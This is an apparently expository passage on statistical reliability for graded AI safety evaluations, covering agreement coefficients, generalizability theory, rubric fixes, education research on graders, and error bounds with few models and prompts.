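Krippendorff's alpha, the coefficient that AISI reports for its automated grader, has the same form, 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) estimates D_e from all the graders' scores pooled. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. For unordered labels every mismatch counts equally, and for numerical scores the distance is the squared difference. In Krippendorff's example, the same ratings by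 four observers give an alpha of 0.74 when treated as unordered labels, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as numbers. AISI's grades of correct, partially correct and incorrect are ordered, but its fourth grade, for no answer, has no obvious place in the order, so the choice of distance would affect AISI's alpha too.

Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, as seven of the 48 possible ratings are in Krippendorff's example. The calculation uses every pair of scores for the same answer and drops any answer that only one grader scored, because there is no other score to compare it with.

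The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variance of the scores into a part due to differences between answers (σ²_a), a part due to some graders being harsher than others (σ²_g), and a remainder (σ²_e). For the mean of k graders, ten Hove and colleagues give two versions:

ICC (absolute agreement) = σ²_a / (σ²_a + (σ²_g + σ²_e)/k)

ICC (consistency) = σ²_a / (σ²_a + σ²_e/k)

The consistency version is unaffected when one grader is uniformly harsher than another. In an invented example, grader 1 scores eight answers 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and grader 2 scores each answer one point lower.

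| Measure | Value (invented scores) | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | a first look at any scores |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | two graders, pass/fail or unordered labels |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 | two graders, ordered scores |
| Krippendorff's alpha, numerical | 0.69 | any number of graders, incomplete scores |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one grader | 0.74 | comparing scores with a fixed standard |
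| ICC, absolute agreement, mean of two | 0.85 | the same, when the final score averages two graders |
| ICC, consistency, one grader | 1.00 | ranking, when the same graders score everything |

If the evaluator only wants to rank the models and both graders score every answer, the one-point difference doesn't affect the ranking, and 1.00 is the right figure. If a model must average at least 3 to pass, the choice of grader could determine whether it passes, so the evaluator needs absolute agreement. Harshness also distorts a ranking when graders divide the models between them. If grader 1 scored models A to D and grader 2 scored E to H, the first four would look a full point safer. Ten Hove and colleagues therefore add part of the harshness variance to the error of a consistency ICC when different graders score different subjects.

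The number of graders in the formula should match the number who produced each published score. An evaluator who double-grades a sample to check the rubric, then has one grader score the rest, should report the single-grader figure. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of the ICC and asks researchers to say which they used, because "ICC = 0.85" alone is ambiguous. It suggests treating values below 0.5 as poor and values above 0.9 as excellent, but adds that no value is acceptable in all circumstances. An ICC can be low simply because the subjects hardly differ, much as kappa was low when nearly every answer passed.

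All of these measures except percent agreement and ordinary kappa depend on the spacing of the scores. Treating a 0-to-4 rubric as numerical assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, and a safety team may well disagree. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's reliability chapter, the assumption is usually defensible with five or more roughly evenly spaced categories, and this rubric has only five.

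### How many items and how many graders

The coefficients above measure how well graders tell answers apart. A published safety score rates a model by averaging over both prompts and graders, so prompts are a second source of error. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, explains that each classical reliability coefficient defines error differently, while generalizability theory estimates several kinds of error at once. Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book.

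Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, describes the design for people who write essays on several prompts for several raters. With models in place of people, the score of model p on item i from grader r is an overall mean plus seven effects:

X_pir = μ + ν_p + ν_i + ν_r + ν_pi + ν_pr + ν_ir + ν_pir,e

Each effect has a variance. The last effect is a residual, which combines the three-way interaction with everything the design leaves out. In this invented example, the models are closer together than the eight in the response matrix.

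| Effect | Variance (invented) | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.10 | lasting differences between models |
| Item | 0.30 | some prompts are harder for every model |
| Grader | 0.05 | one grader is harsher overall |
| Model by item | 0.60 | a model does unusually well or badly on particular prompts |
| Model by grader | 0.01 | a grader favours a particular model |
| Item by grader | 0.05 | a grader is unusually harsh on particular prompts |
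| Residual | 0.40 | all other variation |

When every model answers the same items and the same graders score all the answers, item difficulty and grader harshness affect all models equally and cannot change their ranking. For n_i items and n_r graders, the generalizability coefficient is:

G = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pi/n_i + σ²_pr/n_r + σ²_pir,e/(n_i n_r))

With 30 items and one grader, the generalizability coefficient is G = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.013) = 0.70. For comparisons with a fixed standard, item difficulty and grader harshness also count as error, so the dependability coefficient, Φ, adds σ²_i/n_i + σ²_r/n_r + σ²_ir/(n_i n_r) to the denominator.

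| Items | Graders | Answers from 8 models | Scores to pay for | G (ranking) | Φ (fixed standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 240 | 240 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 2 | 240 | 480 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 1 | 480 | 480 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 2 | 480 | 960 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Adding 30 prompts helps more than adding a second grader when ranking models, because the largest error comes from models doing well on some prompts and badly on others. With 30 prompts, G would be 0.83 even if grading were perfect. A second grader helps more when comparing models with a fixed standard, because adding prompts doesn't reduce the error from relying on one harsh or lenient grader.

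An option that takes less grading is to split 30 prompts evenly between two graders, who each score all eight models on their half. This requires only 240 scores and raises G to 0.72 and Φ to 0.57. However, no answer has two scores, so nobody can check whether the graders agree unless both grade a few of the same prompts.

Adding graders does not reduce chance variation in a model's answers. If the model answers each prompt once and both graders read that answer, this variation adds to the model-by-item variance.

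All these figures depend on what the evaluator wants to claim. The Council of Europe's guidance on language testing distinguishes a test whose exact items are of interest from one whose items represent a larger collection. If the evaluator makes a claim about these 30 prompts alone, a model's particular strengths on them no longer count as error, and G with one grader rises from 0.70 to 0.84. The lower figure applies when a reader takes the score as a measure of safety in general.

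Reliability estimates also depend on whether graders are treated as fixed or as a sample of possible graders. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated three language models scoring 120 short written requests with four wordings of the scoring instructions. The generalizability coefficient was 0.93 when the three models were treated as a sample of capable graders and 0.98 when the conclusion was limited to those three. Ten Hove and colleagues doubt that researchers should ever treat graders as fixed, because the graders in a study are almost always replaceable. An evaluator who always uses the same version of one grading model has a stronger case than most for treating the grader as fixed, at least until the company retires that version.

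Repeated grading by one model overstates reliability because it leaves out differences between grading models and between wordings of the instructions. In Kishore's simulation, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94 across five runs of the same grading model and instructions. When those differences were counted as error, the reliability coefficient for a single score was 0.74. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, while four scores from two models with two wordings each raised it to 0.88.

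An evaluator with a single grader and no repeated scores cannot estimate grader error, even if the test has respectable internal consistency. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had one language model mark short science answers against checklists of ten points. About 5% of the model's marks were wrong, but internal consistency (KR-20) was 0.52 for both the model's marks and the correct marks. In Zhu's simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

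Estimating these variances also takes more data than a small evaluation has. Kishore's estimate of the variance in harshness between the three grading models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. With two graders, a table like the one above is only a rough guide to where the error lies.

### Finding the vague line in a rubric

Graders can agree well overall even when one rubric is unusable. To find that rubric, the evaluator calculates agreement for each item and, where the rubric has separate criteria, for each criterion. Suppose one prompt asks how to get into a locked flat, and its rubric awards a point for each of four criteria. Two graders score the answers of eight models.

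| Rubric line (invented) | Points from grader 1 | Points from grader 2 | Answers on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no step-by-step method | 6 | 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Names no tool made for opening locks | 5 | 5 | 8 of 8 |
| Suggests a lawful way in, such as a locksmith | 7 | 6 | 7 of 8 |
| Handles the request appropriately | 7 | 2 | 3 of 8 |

Five of the graders' six disagreements are on the last line of the rubric, a problem that could be missed from their overall agreement of 81% (26 of 32 marks). "Appropriately" in that line could mean politely or could mean checking that the user lives there. All five disagreements go the same way because grader 1 is using the looser meaning. If they had gone in both directions, careless grading would be a more likely explanation. The evaluator should read the five answers, decide what the line is meant to reward, rewrite it and have both graders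 score all eight answers again. A real example of this kind of fault is the requirement to name the vector in AISI's petunia task.

Eight answers per rubric line are too few to estimate an agreement coefficient. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale, and kappa is undefined when both graders give the same single mark to every answer. A simple count of disagreements works better. Suppose the graders normally disagree on 5% of marks, independently from one answer to the next. Of 120 rubric lines (30 prompts with four lines each), about seven would have two or more disagreements by chance, but fewer than one would have three or more. Three disagreements out of eight are therefore a reasonable signal to reread a line, and five are very unlikely to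 occur by chance.

Breaking agreement down by score also helps, because graders may agree on which answers deserve 0 or 4 but not on what separates a 2 from a 3. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking each category's contribution to kappa, since the overall figure can be good even when agreement on one category is poor.

An evaluator who knows the correct marks can also see which checklist lines a grader gets wrong. Zhu built the science answers from known parts and so knew every correct mark. The grading model made 85 errors on 130 checklist lines, and 25 of them were on five lines. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and refused credit for only 0.1% of those present. A second grader with the same bias would have agreed with it on much of the undeserved credit.

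### Graders who are wrong together

If two graders make the same mistake on the same answers, every agreement coefficient counts the mistake as agreement. Generalizability theory has the same problem. In the invented example with 30 items and one grader, suppose that every available grader gives higher scores to answers that apologise, and that some models apologise more than others for reasons unrelated to safety. If this adds 0.05 to the variance between models, G rises from 0.70 to 0.78, but the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from safety falls from 70% to 52%.

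Kishore built a bias of this kind into the simulation by having the grading models favour longer answers. Their averaged scores correlated at 0.88 with the mean of three simulated human graders and met every conventional standard for agreement that Kishore applied. The bias appeared only when Kishore subtracted the human scores from the model scores and compared the difference with answer length. The grading models gave an extra 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of extra length, about ten words.

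That comparison works only if the evaluator suspects that length is affecting scores and the human graders don't share the preference for longer answers. Language models often make the same errors, as Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, so a second grading model from the same company is a weak check on the first. A person applying the same faulty rubric is not a much better check, because the fault is in the instructions.

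An expert who judges the answers without the rubric provides a more independent check, but its value depends on which answers the expert rereads. In the rare-harm example, any harmful answers that both graders missed are among the 222 that both passed. If there were six, an expert who reread 50 of the 222 at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding none. Rereading only the 18 answers that at least one grader flagged would settle the graders' disagreements but could not find any of the six.

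## Studies of rubric-scored tests in education

Rubrics help graders agree, but often not enough to make scores reliable. Jonsson and Svingby reviewed the research on scoring rubrics in 2007 and found that grading was more consistent with analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately, and with rubrics written for a single topic. Sample answers and training for graders also helped. But Jönsson and Balan (2018) report in *Analytic or Holistic* that most of the assessments in that review fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. In *A review of rubric use in higher education*, Reddy and Andrade (2010) were somewhat more positive. They concluded that rubrics can lead graders to "a relatively common interpretation" of students' work, but called for more rigorous studies.

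### What makes graders agree

Unreliable marking is older than rubrics. Jönsson and Balan describe a 1912 study in which Starch and Elliott had 142 teachers mark English papers out of 100. The marks ran from 60 to 97 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on another. In 2011, Brimi ran a similar study with teachers trained in assessing writing, and the marks ran from 50 to 93. Individual teachers can also be inconsistent. In 1930, Eells had 61 teachers mark the same history and geography work twice, 11 weeks apart, and on most assignments only about a quarter of them gave the same mark again.

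Jönsson and Balan tested whether teachers agree more on grades when they split a large judgement into smaller ones. They randomly divided 24 teachers into two groups and gave both groups four pieces of English writing by each of four 12-year-olds. One group graded each piece as it arrived during a semester, then gave each pupil an overall grade. The other group received everything at once and gave only the overall grade. Agreement on the overall grades was 66% in the first group (kappa 0.60) and 46% in the second (kappa 0.41). Both groups ranked the pupils very consistently, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94, so the teachers mainly disagreed about where one grade ends and the next begins. Such disagreement matters if a safety evaluation has a pass mark. But the experiment covered only four pupils, and the first group split the judgement by assignment, whereas an analytic rubric splits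 it by criterion.

Experienced graders who share a rubric can also give the same answer different scores. In *How Raters Differ*, Sollerman had six experienced teachers rate 74 students on three kinds of oral mathematics test. They seldom gave exactly the same score, and some were systematically stricter than others. In the most conversational kind of test, more of the disagreement was random. The teachers were still confident in their ratings, which suggests that asking graders whether a rubric is clear is a poor substitute for having two of them score the same answers.

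Training graders removes only part of the disagreement between them. Weigle's studies in the 1990s found that training improved graders' understanding of the criteria and made each grader more consistent, but differences between graders remained. Several later studies found little effect. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to grader training is including scored sample answers in its instructions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which such samples made automated scoring notably more accurate.

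The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) also advises that generic rubrics tend to be less reliable than specific ones. A safety evaluator who applies one description of "harmful compliance" to all 30 prompts is using a generic rubric. A specific rubric would list, for each prompt, the dangerous details that an answer must leave out. AISI likewise has separate grading guidance for each question.

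These lessons apply well to safety evaluations because they are about graders. Having few models is a problem only if their answers are too similar to test the whole rubric.

### Variation between tasks

When graders are trained, the choice of tasks can matter far more than the choice of grader. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied generalizability theory to five practical tests. In one science test, fifth- and sixth-graders investigated which paper towel absorbed the most water and whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places. In a Californian test, students moved between five stations, including one where they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three graders scored the students' written answers from 0 to 4. In the two military tests, retired non-commissioned officers watched sailors and Marines do tasks from their jobs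 and marked each step right or wrong.

| Test | People | Tasks | Graders | Share of variance from person by task | Coefficient for one task, one grader | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | about 50 | 2 | 2 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 3 | 2 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 5 | 3 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 26 | 11 | 2 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
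| Marine riflemen | 150 | 35 | 2 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Person-by-task variance corresponds to model-by-item variance in the invented variance table. It arises when, for example, one student does well on the paper towels task and badly on the bugs task, and another does the reverse. In all five tests, graders' harshness and their favouring of particular people or tasks contributed zero or negligible variance. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained grader may be enough for tests like these.

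These figures also suggest what item-rest correlation to expect from a sound item. The coefficient for one task is roughly the correlation between two tasks on the same test. If 30 equally good prompts correlated with one another at 0.15, the figure for school science, each would have an item-rest correlation of about 0.35. With the Marines' figure of 0.12, it would be about 0.31. An item-rest correlation of 0.3 is therefore little reason to suspect a prompt.

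Shavelson and colleagues recommend using more tasks to raise reliability, rather than the traditional method of choosing similar items, because very similar tasks may represent the subject badly. Using similar tasks also didn't make scores consistent. In another part of the science test, students used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six black boxes, and those who did well on one box often did worse on another, even though the tasks were nearly identical.

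A dependable score on the California test would have required about two and a half hours of 15-minute tasks per student. A model can answer 30 extra prompts in minutes, so the added work for a safety evaluator is mainly writing good prompts and grading the answers.

Some of the apparent variation between tasks may come from testing people only once. Twenty-six of the science students did two tasks in May and again in October. Differences in how students did on particular tasks on particular occasions accounted for 59% of the variance. Lasting differences between tasks accounted for 32%, and lasting differences between students accounted for only 4%, partly because nearly all the students scored well.

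Cronbach and three colleagues pointed out in 1997 that a test given on a single occasion mixes the two kinds of task variation. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, by the same team as the 1993 study, addresses this objection. The distinction matters because repeating a task reduces only the variation between occasions, while adding new tasks reduces both kinds.

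In the invented variance table, the model-by-item variance of 0.60 also mixes the two kinds. If 65% of it were chance variation between runs, as the science students' results would imply, averaging five answers per prompt would reduce the 0.60 to 0.29. With 30 prompts and one grader, the generalizability coefficient would rise from 0.70 to 0.75, even if grading error stayed the same. The real share for models could be quite different, since the students had five months to learn or forget.

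The students' scores also depended on how the researchers tested them. In the same science study, 186 students did the electricity and bug tasks in four ways: under observation, by recording their work in a notebook, in a computer simulation and through short written questions. They averaged 3.90 out of 6 points in the simulation and 1.85 on the written questions. Notebook scores were close to observers' scores, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.71 on the two tasks, but the average agreement between any two methods was only 0.42. A model's written answer about how it would handle a dangerous request may similarly be a poor guide to what it does when it has real tools, though the student data cannot show how large that gap would be.

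### Human and AI graders on the same essays

Song and colleagues found less variation between tasks and more between graders. Thirty university students of Mandarin each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails (120 texts in all). Two human graders who had worked on the official exam scored every text from 0 to 6. Seven language models (four versions of ChatGPT, two of Gemini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did the same, using the official rubric and sample answers at several score levels. The table gives the variances of the overall scores.

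| Source of variance | Stories, human graders | Stories, AI graders | Emails, human graders | Emails, AI graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Task | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.000 |
| Grader | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Student by task | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Student by grader | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Task by grader | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
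| Residual | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

With two stories, two emails and two graders, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the human graders and 0.71 for the AI graders. The AI graders differed less in average harshness than the human graders, but the residual in their scores was about four and a half times as large. All seven models are now out of date. The analysis treats them as interchangeable, so 0.71 describes two AI graders picked at random from a group that includes the weak ChatGPT-3.5. An evaluator who picked the best of the seven would probably have done better.

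For the human graders, student-by-task variance was 14% of the total for stories and 26% for emails, well below the shares in the performance tests. Adding a second human grader therefore helped more here, cutting the number of tasks of each type needed for a reliability of 0.80 from four to two. Shavelson and colleagues' conclusion that one trained grader may be enough does not hold for every test.

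High agreement on a prompt does not make it a good guide to other prompts. On a single email task, the expected correlation between two human graders was:

(0.504 + 0.297) / (0.504 + 0.297 + 0.054 + 0.088) = 0.85

This figure applies only to that one email. If the score has to represent other emails too, the student-by-task variance of 0.297 no longer counts in the numerator, and the figure falls to 0.53. For stories, it fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The graders agreed more on the emails, but a score on one story was a slightly better guide to other stories than a score on one email was to other emails. This reversal was larger for the AI graders, whose figures fell from 0.65 to 0.29 for emails and from 0.54 to 0.39 for stories.

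Extra AI graders could not have made up for having so few emails. With two emails per student, even an unlimited number of AI graders would raise the coefficient only to 0.345 / (0.345 + 0.433/2), or 0.61.

Part of that limit may come from the AI graders. Both sets of graders read the same emails, so student-by-task variance should have been about equal in the two sets of scores if it reflected only the students' writing. It was 0.433 for the AI graders and 0.297 for the humans. With 30 students and two human graders, the difference could be due to chance, or the AI graders may have shared some errors.

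For both types of task, one human and two AI graders gave more reliable scores than three AI graders. For emails, however, one human and one AI grader gave more reliable scores than one human and two AI graders, because a simple average of three graders' scores gives the AI scores two-thirds of the weight. A safety evaluator who adds AI scores to a few human ones should therefore choose the weights deliberately.

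### Choosing questions from a pretest

Finding weak questions is harder than checking graders, and few developers of automatically graded tests report how they tried to do it. *A comprehensive item pretesting study to develop an automated short-answer grading platform* (Kılıç, Cüvitoğlu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 110 studies of automated short-answer grading, none of which described in detail how its questions were developed or pretested. Kılıç and colleagues studied three subjects taught at Turkish universities: the history of the Turkish revolution, the Turkish language, and science literacy (with questions about climate change). They wrote 50 questions per subject, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and tried them on 488 history students, 94 language students and 109 science students. They then selected 25 questions per subject by difficulty and item-total correlation, and subject experts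 replaced one history question and one science question.

The final analysis covered 73 of the selected questions, and 12 of them had item-total correlations below 0.20. Seven of the 12 were below 0.14, which is about the correlation an unrelated question would have with a 50-question total that includes it. All 12 were history or Turkish questions. The lowest correlation in science was 0.26.

An evaluator can learn more from reading the weak questions than from their correlations. Four of the five history questions with correlations below 0.20 ask what would have happened if events had gone differently, such as if the Ottoman Empire and Germany had won the First World War. On one of them, about losing the Battle of Sakarya, 488 students averaged 0.05 out of 2 and the correlation was 0.06. Either the students knew too little or the rubric accepted too few answers. A Turkish grammar question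 had a correlation of 0.04 because nearly everyone got it right. Both questions contribute little to a ranking, but only the history question gives an evaluator a reason to check the rubric.

Kılıç and colleagues then gave the selected questions to between 387 and 780 students per subject and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the answers. They tested whether a question's discrimination in the pretest predicted how well the model's grades matched a human expert's, measured by weighted kappa. The correlation was 0.68 across 24 questions in history, but only 0.07 in Turkish and 0.16 in science.

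The history result depends heavily on the five "what if" questions, each of which had a kappa of 0.61 or lower. Across the other 19 history questions, the correlation falls to about 0.43. Low discrimination was therefore partly a sign of a question type that is hard to grade, and a careful reader could have spotted that type before any student answered.

The published results do not include discrimination values for the later, larger groups, so they do not show whether the questions that seemed to discriminate well in the pretest continued to do so. Some decline is likely, because some of the questions chosen for their high correlations probably had them by chance. The expected decline is larger when the pretest class is small, because each correlation has a wider margin of error.

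Choosing questions by discrimination is the part of educational practice that depends most on having many independent students. The smallest pretest here had 94 students, while the invented evaluation has eight models. Because these models are related, they probably provide less information than eight unrelated students would.

Small samples also make variance estimates imprecise. In Shavelson and colleagues' analysis of 26 students on two occasions, six of the 15 estimated variances were negative, which is impossible for a true variance. The researchers set them to zero, as is standard. An evaluator with eight models can still use the general finding that tasks are often a large source of error.

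Developers with only a few test takers can learn more by talking to them. Kılıç and colleagues cite advice to begin by having about ten people think aloud as they answer, so that ambiguous questions are caught before the statistical analysis. In their study, a science expert interviewed four students for about half an hour each. The students' ratings of how hard the questions were correlated at 0.66 with the average scores of the 109 students in the pretest. The interviewees consistently found three questions difficult, often left them blank, and blamed unfamiliar concepts. The interviews did not significantly predict how well Gemini's grades would match the expert's. A safety evaluator could look for similar problems by comparing all eight models' answers to a prompt and checking whether they interpreted the request the same way.

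## Calculations of error with few models and few prompts

With only eight models, chance affects item-rest correlations so much that a sound prompt will often look faulty.

### How far off a correlation can be

The statistician Ronald Fisher found an approximate way to measure the error in a correlation r, by first converting it to another scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models tested. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true correlation. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula because each item's correlation uses one pair of numbers per model, however long the test is.

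The table uses a correlation of 0.30, which is close to what the performance tests in education imply for a sound item.

| Unrelated models | 95% interval around an observed 0.30 | Negative correlations expected among 30 items that all truly correlate at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.51 to 0.83 | 7.3 |
| 30 | −0.07 to 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 0.05 to 0.51 | 0.3 |

An evaluator would need about 44 unrelated models before the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.30 excluded zero. With eight models, about a quarter of sound items show a negative correlation by chance, and about a quarter of items with a true correlation of zero show a correlation of 0.30 or more.

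Suppose 27 of the 30 invented prompts are sound, with a true correlation of 0.30, and three have reversed rubrics and a true correlation of −0.30. With eight models, the evaluator should expect about nine negative correlations, of which two or three belong to the reversed items. Rereading nine prompts takes an afternoon and would probably be worthwhile. Deleting all nine would remove a quarter of the sound prompts and might still leave a reversed one in the test. With 60 models, the evaluator should expect about three negative correlations, nearly all from the reversed items.

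Adding prompts hardly helps. It makes the total more reliable, which slightly raises the correlation of every sound item. If the total has a reliability of 0.80 and extra prompts make it perfect, a correlation of 0.30 rises to 0.34, and its interval with eight models is still −0.48 to 0.84. A longer test also has more sound items that can look faulty. With eight models and 300 prompts that each have a true correlation of 0.34, about 65 would show a negative correlation by chance.

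Fisher's approximation is rough with only eight models. It assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed, but a rubric from 0 to 4 gives a few repeated values. A single model can also change the result a great deal. In the invented response matrix, item 5 has an item-rest correlation of about 0.22, which would be 0.07 without model A and 0.44 without model D.

Testing eight models can still reveal a strongly reversed item. Candidate item B had a correlation of −0.84, with an interval of −0.97 to −0.33, and a sound item would have a correlation that low far less than 1% of the time. Weaker negative correlations are harder to interpret, since a correlation of −0.30 from eight models is compatible with a true value of 0.50.

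An evaluator who calls a prompt weak usually means that it will work badly on the next models too, and sampling error matters for that claim. If the evaluator cares only about these eight models, the correlation describes how they scored, and the only errors left come from the grading and from chance variation in the answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly recommends reading results from very few models as descriptions of those models.

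### Related models

The intervals above assume unrelated models, but it isn't always obvious which models are related. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, two Meta models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, as expected, since one was apparently built on the other. A Google model and a model from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

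Several recent studies have estimated how many independent models a group of related ones is worth. They use a formula from survey sampling, where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between models acting as judges was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

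These figures describe combined votes, so they don't apply directly to item discrimination. A correlation depends on differences between models, so a mistake that all eight make equally lowers the item's mean without changing the correlation. Quirks that only some of the models share do distort the correlation.

For an item with no true relation to the test, the effective number of test takers is roughly:

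n² / Σ(c_ij × t_ij)

The sum covers every ordered pair of models, including each model with itself. c_ij is the correlation between two models' departures from the average on the item, and t_ij is the correlation between their departures from the average total score. Suppose the eight invented models come from three companies, which made three, three and two of them. If both correlations are 0.7 within a company and zero between companies, the effective number of models is 64 / (8 + 14 × 0.49), or 4.3. With four unrelated models, the interval around an observed 0.30 would be −0.93 to 0.98. If each company's models were identical, there would be only three distinct test takers, and Fisher's formula would divide by zero.

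Testing a more varied set of models would help more than adding another version from the same company. Older and smaller open-weight models are cheap to run, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that their errors would be less alike than those of the strongest models. However, a prompt that separates weak models from strong ones may not separate the strong ones from each other.

### What repeated runs add

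If an evaluator runs every prompt 20 times on eight models, the response matrix can have 160 rows. Treating these as 160 test takers would give an interval of 0.15 to 0.43 around a correlation of 0.30, which looks like solid evidence that the item works. *A validity-guided workflow* calls this pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of separate things. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that separate runs of one model may be independent draws from its range of answers, but they all come from the same parameters and training.

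*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case of comparing two models, in which every rerun gives identical results. The reruns add no evidence, but a test that counts them as new data can reach any level of statistical significance. The usual correction is to treat each model's answers as a cluster, but this also works poorly with few models. *GYROval* (2026) states that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. It cites a minimum of about 50 clusters.

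Repeating runs reduces noise in each cell of the matrix, which can considerably increase item discrimination. If half the variance in an item's scores is chance variation between runs, averaging many runs would raise the item's true correlation from 0.30 to 0.42. With eight models, the interval would still be very wide (−0.40 to 0.87), but the expected number of negative correlations among 30 such items would fall from about seven to about five. With single runs, the same reduction would require about 14 unrelated models. The benefit is smaller when models answer more consistently between runs.

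For a model's average score, the gain from repetition has a ceiling. If a model answers N problems R times each, the variance of its average is:

(σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

Here σ_b² is the variance between problems in the model's chance of passing, and μ_w is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Running each problem more times reduces only the second term. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. The models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%.

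Zhou and colleagues also show that if an evaluator pools all the runs as if they were independent, the interval is about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99 problems alone. They recommend two or three runs in a pilot study, mainly to learn how much results vary between runs. They ran their models at a low temperature of 0.3, and programming answers are easy to grade, so the ceiling could be higher for open-ended safety prompts. Still, most of the harmful prompts that Larsen repeated kept the same label on every run.

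### The error of the overall score

A model's overall score can be informative even when the correlations for single items are not, because its error depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a model passes all 30 prompts. If it fails a share p of all prompts of this kind, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is 9.5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

If a model passes all 30 prompts, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above 9.5% with one-sided 95% confidence, but not lower rates. For example, a model that fails 5% of such prompts would still pass all 30 about 21% of the time.

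Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this bound, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983, to safety testing. To rule out a failure rate of 1% at the same level of confidence, an evaluator needs 299 prompts without a failure. Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If the choice is between an elevated failure rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s, a clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by:

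((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))ⁿ

If a model shows no failures on 30 prompts, the odds that its failure rate is 10% rather than 5% fall to about a fifth of what they were. The odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by only 14%, and halving them would take 138 prompts without a failure. Thirty prompts can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

The calculation also shows why discrimination matters for the overall score. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test elicits harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. A single pass on that test cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If both models fail 90% of the time, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. A few prompts that discriminate as well as the first test would be as informative as hundreds of ordinary ones, but an evaluator with eight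 models would struggle to identify them from correlations.

Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but writers often produce several variants of one scenario. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of problems. When they came from ten templates, with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to give the effective number of independent prompts, where m is the number of variants per source and ρ is the correlation between variants.

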